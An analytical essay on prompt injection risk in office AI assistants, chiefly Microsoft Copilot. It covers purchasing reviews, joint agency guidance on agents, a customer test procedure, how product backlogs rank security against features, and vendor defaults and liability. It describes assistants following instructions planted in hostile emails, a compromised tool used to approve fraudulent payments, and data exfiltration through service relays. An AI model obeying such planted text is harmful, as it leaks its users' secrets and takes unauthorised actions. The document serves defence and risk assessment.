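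A yes answer can also describe anything from a questionnaire with one line on AI to a month of attempted attacks. Only periodic reviews could catch a feature added after approval, and by these figures 60% of organisations either check once or have no process at all.

The same survey's questions about suppliers suggest what these processes involve. In it, 66% of organisations evaluate how mature their suppliers' security is and 65% involve security staff in purchasing, but only 27% rehearse an incident or a recovery. The World Economic Forum concludes that supplier risk management often amounts to a compliance checklist. Rehearsing an incident involving an assistant would force somebody to ask how much harm a stolen mailbox would do and whether anyone could detect the theft.

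### "Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks"

Government security agencies now give blunter advice than most purchasing reviews do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* was published in May 2026 as joint guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, the other members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance. It recommends never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It also suggests asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent or could be eliminated.

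One of their invented scenarios could describe the manufacturer. An organisation has an agent handle purchasing approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid friction, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it checks those permissions only on the first day. Other agents come to rely on its decisions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. This triggers no alarm because the log records the changes and payments as a trusted agent's normal work.

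The agencies are also cautious about testing because, they say, current evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording and capture only part of real conditions. They conclude that this makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". If they are right, a more diligent security team could not have obtained the measurement missing from the manufacturer's review just by asking for it.

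The agencies' rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because "low-risk" could describe the task or the access it requires. Summarising an inbox seems a trivial task, but almost any use of a mailbox involves sensitive access. If the rule is about access, it would rule out Cowork and Autopilot for most office workers. The agencies' emphasis on limiting privileges suggests that they mean access. It is less clear whether the rule covers a Copilot that only answers questions, since they define agents as systems that take actions.

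Five months earlier, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the agencies behind the guidance, had published a different test, David C's, which is whether the system can tolerate its residual risk. Under this test, the manufacturer could let a junior buyer use Copilot on ordinary supplier mail, because losing that mailbox would be embarrassing but bearable, and refuse it to the person who negotiates the largest contracts. The joint guidance would probably rule out an agent for both. David C's test fits real organisations better, but it works only if somebody estimates the loss honestly, and a manager who has already promised the savings may not. An organisation that cannot make the estimate is safer with the stricter joint guidance.

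David C also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and advises them to prefer vendors who understand how their product reduces it. The joint guidance is weaker here because it recommends "robust input validation and sanitisation" for everything an agent reads, and nobody can reliably sanitise an email.

### A short review procedure

The steps below use checks that a customer can carry out without the vendor's help. The steps are based on the assumption that Copilot sometimes follows instructions in a hostile email, but they would not measure how often it does so for the manufacturer.

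1. **Begin with the sender.** For each feature, list who can put text in front of the assistant, what the assistant can then open, and how data could leave. The NHS assessment began with the user's prompt and missed the attacker. Include the features that came switched on.

2. **Write down the worst case and find someone to accept it.** For the purchasing department, that might be Hansen learning every price limit, or a payment going to a false account. The person who signs needs the authority to say no. If nobody will sign, drop that use or give the assistant to people with less access.

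3. **Reduce access before handing out licences.** Correct the sharing settings on the most damaging files, hide the sites that Copilot does not need, and decide on web search, connectors and outside email one at a time.

4. **Plant test items.** Put a labelled dummy message or file in the inbox, Sent Items, Drafts, a SharePoint site and a laptop folder, then ask Copilot about each. It takes an hour, and it would have revealed the fault of January 2026. Repeat it every month, because Microsoft can change the code at any time.

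5. **Test the logs with a harmless injection.** Send an email from an outside account that asks for something trivial, such as a particular word in any summary. Whether Copilot complies matters less than whether the security team can work out afterwards which email was responsible. If they can't, they would not be able to investigate a real theft.

6. **Add tools slowly.** The joint guidance recommends widening an agent's access and independence in stages, and having a person approve anything with a high impact. It also says that the operator should decide which actions need approval, and not the agent. Start with actions that someone can undo, such as drafting a reply. Keep the phone call to the supplier before any change of bank account, whatever the agent's summary says.

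7. **Give the approval an expiry date.** Six months is a reasonable guess for products that change this fast. The approval should also lapse when the vendor adds a tool, a connector or a new model supplier. At half a day to a day for each update, by Lugo's estimate, even a small company could keep up with the changes that matter, if someone has the job of reading the vendor's notices.

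## How security competes with features when products are planned

A vendor's product team has usually spent months planning a new connector, and put off other work to make room for it, by the time customers read the notice about it. The team keeps a backlog, a list of features, repairs and improvements that is always longer than its engineers can finish. A safer design for an assistant has to compete for a place near the top of that list.

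### How a product team ranks its work

Methods differ between companies, but many teams estimate what an item is worth, allow for the chance that it will disappoint, and divide by the effort:

priority = (value × chance of success) / engineer-weeks

Deadlines change the order in which a company builds features. If the sales staff have promised a large customer a connector by November, it will be worth much less in December, so planners move it up the list.

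Defences against prompt injection rank poorly when planners weigh value against effort. The effort is open-ended because a team can tell when a connector is finished, but not when the assistant has stopped following instructions planted in outside content. The value is the harm prevented, which is hard to estimate because there has been no confirmed theft through an office assistant. If a theft did occur, most of the loss would fall on the customer.

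The stronger defences also make the product less useful, as the tests of CaMeL showed. In Ho's article *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, Ken Archer, a Microsoft product manager, calls the choice between access to documents and exposure to indirect attacks "a fundamental trade-off". Microsoft also expected newer models to become better at telling instructions from data. A team that agrees has a reason to postpone an expensive redesign, since next year's model might make it unnecessary.

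A researcher's report gives the vendor a deadline, because the researcher will eventually publish. Closing the reported attack route is usually a small, well-defined job, so teams do it first. Over a few years, ranking work this way tends to produce many separate fixes and no redesign, which looks a lot like Copilot's history since EchoLeak.

### An invented backlog

Suppose a team building an office assistant must choose between a safer design and a new connector. The safer design would prevent outsiders' text from triggering any action or loading anything from the web. The connector would let the assistant read customers' sales databases, including whatever strangers type into the contact form on a customer's website.

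A serious theft would cost the vendor $10 million in refunds, staff time and lost renewals, and its customers $190 million. The safer design would cut the yearly chance of such a theft from 4% to 1%, and the connector would raise it by one percentage point.

| Effect over a year | Safer design | New connector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's sales | −$0.1m | +$2.5m |
| Vendor's expected theft losses | $0.3m saved | $0.1m added |
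| Total for the vendor | $0.2m | $2.4m |
| Usefulness to customers, beyond the price they pay | −$0.9m | +$1.1m |
| Customers' expected theft losses | $5.7m saved | $1.9m added |
| Total for vendor and customers | $5.0m | $1.6m |
| Engineer-weeks | 20 | 12 |
| Vendor's total per engineer-week | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint total per engineer-week | $250,000 | $133,000 |

If the team counts only the vendor's gains and losses, the connector comes out ahead by 20 to 1, but the safer design leads by almost 2 to 1 when the team also counts those of its customers.

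A more pessimistic view of the risk would not change the vendor's ranking. While the vendor bears only $10 million of each theft, the safer design would have to cut the yearly chance by 41 percentage points to match the connector, and the chance is only 4% to begin with. The vendor's share of the loss matters much more. If that share is *L* million dollars, the two items tie when

(0.03*L* − 0.1) / 20 = (2.5 − 0.01*L*) / 12,

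which gives *L* ≈ 91. The vendor would have to bear about $91 million of the $200 million before its own interest favoured the safer design.

The joint ranking is also uncertain. If the connector were worth more than $2.5 million to customers beyond its price, instead of $1.1 million, it would rank higher on both counts. A real team would know none of these figures well, but it would know some better than others. The connector's sales estimate comes from customers who have asked for it by name, while the 4% is a guess, so the team will probably give the sales estimate more weight in a planning meeting.

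### What the Cyber Safety Review Board found

Outsiders rarely see how vendors weigh security against features. The best view of Microsoft's choices comes from the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Hackers linked to China had used a Microsoft signing key, which vouches for a user's identity, to read the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. The attack did not involve AI, but the Board, a panel of government and industry members, looked closely at how Microsoft weighed security against other aims and found "a corporate culture that deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management".

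After a large cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing its signing keys by hand and did not prioritise an automatic replacement system. As a result, a 2016 key that it had meant to retire in March 2021 still worked in 2023. Customers notice an outage within minutes, whereas an old key does no harm until somebody steals it. The invented backlog has the same imbalance between a definite gain and a possible loss.

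Customers bore much of the burden and also had to find the problem. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid for a premium licence that included the necessary log. The Board said vendors should stop charging extra for such logs.

It also recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider holding back new features until security had substantially improved, and that teams fully assess and address security risks before releasing a feature. Taken literally, the second recommendation would have ruled out Copilot, because nobody can fully address prompt injection.

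### "Do security"

Microsoft's chief executive responded that May with *Prioritizing security above all else* (Nadella, 2024), which told employees to "Do security" when they faced a trade-off between security and another priority, in some cases putting it ahead of new features. Part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress on security. Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security* reports that security also became a "Core Priority" in every employee's evaluation.

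Bill Gates gave much the same instruction in a 2002 email, telling staff to choose security over adding features. The Board quoted the email and concluded that Microsoft had since drifted away from that principle. A second memo is therefore weak evidence of lasting change, though the links to pay and evaluation should give it more force. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* adds that Microsoft halted development of its core software for the 2002 effort but not this time, when it was rushing to add AI to its products.

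Microsoft does this work under the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), which it began in November 2023. By April 2025 the initiative had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant sign-in methods protect 99.97% of the company's user and device pairs, and that the company has removed 1.4 million unused apps. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as reached, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress.

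This is a serious response to the weaknesses the Board described, most of which concerned identities and keys. A company can count these weaknesses and work through them until few remain. Progress against prompt injection cannot be expressed as a percentage in the same way. Microsoft's summary of the July report does not mention prompt injection, although the company has published guidance on indirect prompt injection under the same initiative.

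One tool in the July report could help Copilot more directly. Microsoft built a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, identity settings, network and running state together to find flaws that only matter in combination. Its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings. ReLeak exploited such a combination, in which a manipulated model passed an address to a service that would open it. Microsoft does not say in its summary whether it has run the system on Copilot.

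### What Microsoft switched on

In his memo, Nadella defined "Secure by Default" as protections that are on, need no extra effort and are not optional. The table compares several Copilot releases with the setting that keeps outside email away from Copilot.

| Change | Default | What administrators could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot Chat in Office apps, from September 2025 | On, included in the subscription | Turn it off for some or all users, by September 2026 |
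| Copilot app on Windows computers, from June 2026 | Installs by itself, except in the European Economic Area | Opt out |
| Anthropic's models, from January 2026 | On for most business customers, off in the EU, EFTA countries and the UK | Turn them off and lose some features |
| Models run by OpenAI, from July 2026 | Off for 15 days, then on | Refuse them and perhaps lose some features |
| Keeping outside email away from Copilot, in preview from June 2026 | Off | Turn it on |

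Copilot Chat matters most here because it came without a separate purchase. Microsoft (2025) announced in December that it had added awareness of the user's inbox and calendar, so a product many customers knew as a web chatbot could now draw on mail from strangers. Asböck (2026) reports in *Disabling Copilot Chat and Work IQ Chat for Copilot Premium and Basic* that administrators can now disable Copilot Chat, but that the suite then shows errors in places where Microsoft overlooked its own Copilot integration. Asböck also notes that the Swiss Parliament had discussed the default activation earlier in the year.

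The app is weaker evidence because it adds an icon, not new access to data. Microsoft (2025) announced the automatic installation in September 2025. The plan was delayed, and Microsoft (2026) had it on hold in March before resuming it in June. In the notice, Microsoft tells administrators to inform users first and states, "No compliance considerations identified".

Model changes affect security more directly, because a new model may respond differently to the same hostile email. Microsoft gave administrators a month to refuse Anthropic's models before turning them on, and itelio's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences*, a copy of the notice, warns that some features need them. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) allowed 15 days, from 9 to 24 July, for the models OpenAI runs on its own servers. A newer model may well resist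 injections better, but a customer could hardly confirm that in two weeks.

Microsoft (2026) recommends ten settings to administrators, saying that they "improve adoption, satisfaction, and retention" and help to move customers from "at-risk" to "healthy". Here, "at-risk" seems to mean mainly that a customer may use Copilot too little. The settings include web search and the transcription of Teams meetings, both of which can bring outsiders' words into Copilot's context. Microsoft also says that the settings support governance and compliance, and that administrators' security policies still apply to web search.

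Microsoft has a lot of money to gain from selling more Copilot subscriptions. Only 3% of Microsoft 365's 450 million business users had bought Copilot by March 2026, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). At the list price of $30 a month, each further percentage point would bring in about $1.6 billion a year (4.5 million × $360).

In May Microsoft began selling a $99 bundle, E7, that contains the top office suite, Copilot, the agent console Agent 365 and access controls. Bought separately, the first three would have cost $105 from July. Agent 365 costs $15 a month on its own, so customers pay extra to keep track of their agents, much as the State Department had paid extra for its log.

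Prices for the ordinary suites also rose in July. One common plan went from $36 to $39 a month, and Microsoft attributed the increases to AI such as Copilot Chat and to added security and management tools (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft to increase Office suite prices across the board starting July 2026*). A company that switches Copilot Chat off still pays the higher price.

Leaving the outside-email setting off by default is defensible, given how much useful mail it blocks. The timing is harder to defend, because general release is due two years after EchoLeak became public, and Microsoft has added new models, agents and ways of creating files in the meantime. None of this proves that Microsoft's planners put features ahead of security.

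### The case for Microsoft

In its latest bounty year, Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 outside researchers for finding security flaws, up from $17 million to 344 the year before, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. A live hacking event focused on cloud and AI products accounted for $2.3 million of the latest total. Microsoft has also begun to reward important findings outside its formal programmes, a change that might have earned Adam Logue a bounty. The totals cover every Microsoft product, so they don't show how much was for flaws in assistants.

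Microsoft's researchers have also published much of the useful work on prompt injection, including Spotlighting, FIDES and the email contest, so competitors and critics can use it. Microsoft fixed each published Copilot flaw, in some cases after months, and nobody has shown that criminals used one before it was fixed. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced an AI Transparency Initiative with more than 40 organisations. It aims to let customers reconstruct what happened between a request to a model and the outcome, which could reveal thefts that now go unnoticed.

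Practitioners also see improvement, from a low starting point. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch, 42 months earlier, "staggering".

Holding back a useful product would also cost the same customers money. Suppose Copilot saves each of the manufacturer's 40 buyers one hour a week, worth €40, for 45 weeks of the year. The annual saving is €72,000, or about €58,000 after licence fees of €30 per buyer per month. If losing the department's price limits would cost €500,000, withholding Copilot would be worthwhile only if it removed a yearly risk of theft above about 12%. These figures are invented as well, and one very sensitive negotiation could reverse the result. But a vendor that delayed its assistant until prompt injection was solved would make this choice for every customer, including those with little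 to steal.

Customers can refuse features they disagree with. Digital Today reports that the European Parliament's IT department blocked Microsoft's AI function on lawmakers' devices. That works for an institution with its own specialists, but a small firm is more likely to keep features that are on by default.

### Is the limit technical?

The lack of a known fix explains much of why assistants remain vulnerable, and planning may have little to do with it. Google and OpenAI have different managers and different products, yet their assistants have also followed planted instructions. Databases use parameterised queries to keep data separate from commands, but companies cannot buy an equivalent for language models because no one has invented one.

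Suppose that, in the invented backlog, the safer design cut the yearly chance of theft only from 4% to 3%, because attackers soon found harmful actions that it still allowed. The joint benefit would fall to $1 million, or $50,000 per engineer-week, and the connector would rank higher even if the team counted its customers' possible losses in full. A technical limit on the defence can therefore lead to the same decision as indifference to customers, and an outsider who sees only the decision can't tell which one caused it.

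The technical explanation does not account well for some of these cases. Engineers have long known how to find servers that fetch addresses for strangers, yet Bing and Teams both served as relays. Whether a new model is on or off when it arrives is purely a matter of choice. Microsoft left Anthropic's models off in the EU and UK but turned them on elsewhere, although the technology was the same.

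The relays may simply have happened because Microsoft is very large and nobody had the job of comparing Copilot's image list with Bing's features. The Board could distinguish oversights from the effects of priorities because it interviewed Microsoft and 19 other organisations and received internal accounts. No comparable inquiry has examined Copilot, so how much of the problem comes from priorities is a matter of judgement. Priorities seem to explain little about the injections themselves, but a considerable amount about the defaults.

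### What ended the SQL injection era

SQL injection is a useful test of the technical explanation because a fix was available long before attacks peaked. Java programmers could use parameterised queries in the late 1990s, and David C dates the peak to around 2010. For more than a decade, the problem was that many developers did not use parameterised queries.

The unsafe way to build database queries was often the easier one. Until version 7 in 2015, PHP, the language behind a large share of websites, kept an old set of database functions that did not support parameters, although safer alternatives had existed for about ten years. Many tutorials taught the old functions, and code that joined a visitor's text to a command worked in a demonstration. Meanwhile, popular web frameworks began to build queries with parameters by default. Leaks gave site owners a reason to care about security, but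 the defaults meant that developers got the safe version without having to choose it.

The history of SQL injection supports the view that defaults matter more than memos, but it is a poor precedent for AI assistants. A parameterised query does everything the unsafe query did, whereas an assistant that ignores outside email no longer does what the purchasing department bought it for, so users and the vendor's sales staff resist a safe default. The harm from SQL injection was also hard to deny because stolen customer databases turned up for sale, while a supplier who learns a buyer's price limit from an assistant has every reason to keep quiet.

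In one way, assistants should be easier to improve than websites were. SQL injection affected millions of separately written websites, and repairing or replacing them took a decade. A handful of companies run the main office assistants on their own servers, and each can change a default for all its customers within weeks. If these companies wanted to improve their assistants, they could do it in far less than a decade.

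### Who pays for a theft

In the invented backlog, the order changed when the vendor bore about $91 million of a $200 million loss. Vendors bear far less under ordinary contracts, because cloud providers commonly limit their liability to roughly what the customer paid in the previous year. For the manufacturer's 40 Copilot licences at $30 a month each, that limit would be $14,400, against an estimated loss of €500,000.

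European law puts little pressure on vendors to protect their customers' company secrets. Under data protection law, a customer that suffers a breach of personal data normally has to report it to the regulator within 72 hours, which puts much of the legal burden on the customer. A supplier's price limit is not personal data, so leaking it may trigger no duty at all. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software but compensates only individuals, not businesses. From September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. This gives a vendor little extra reason to redesign an assistant while nobody detects any exploitation.

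Law and customer pressure may have more effect on defaults. Microsoft exempted the European Economic Area from the automatic installation of the Copilot app, and its regional settings for Anthropic's models also follow legal borders. Microsoft did not give a reason in its notices, but regulators probably had some influence. The Dutch public bodies that advised against Copilot obtained changes without suing.

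Large customers could use the same leverage on liability, if they asked for terms a vendor could reasonably accept. No vendor will accept liability for every email that fools a model, but one might accept a higher limit for data thefts that pass through its own servers, such as the relays in Teams and Bing, because only the vendor can inspect and close those routes. Such a clause would raise the priority of work that engineers already know how to finish. The customer would still have to prove how the data left, and with today's logs the manufacturer probably could not.
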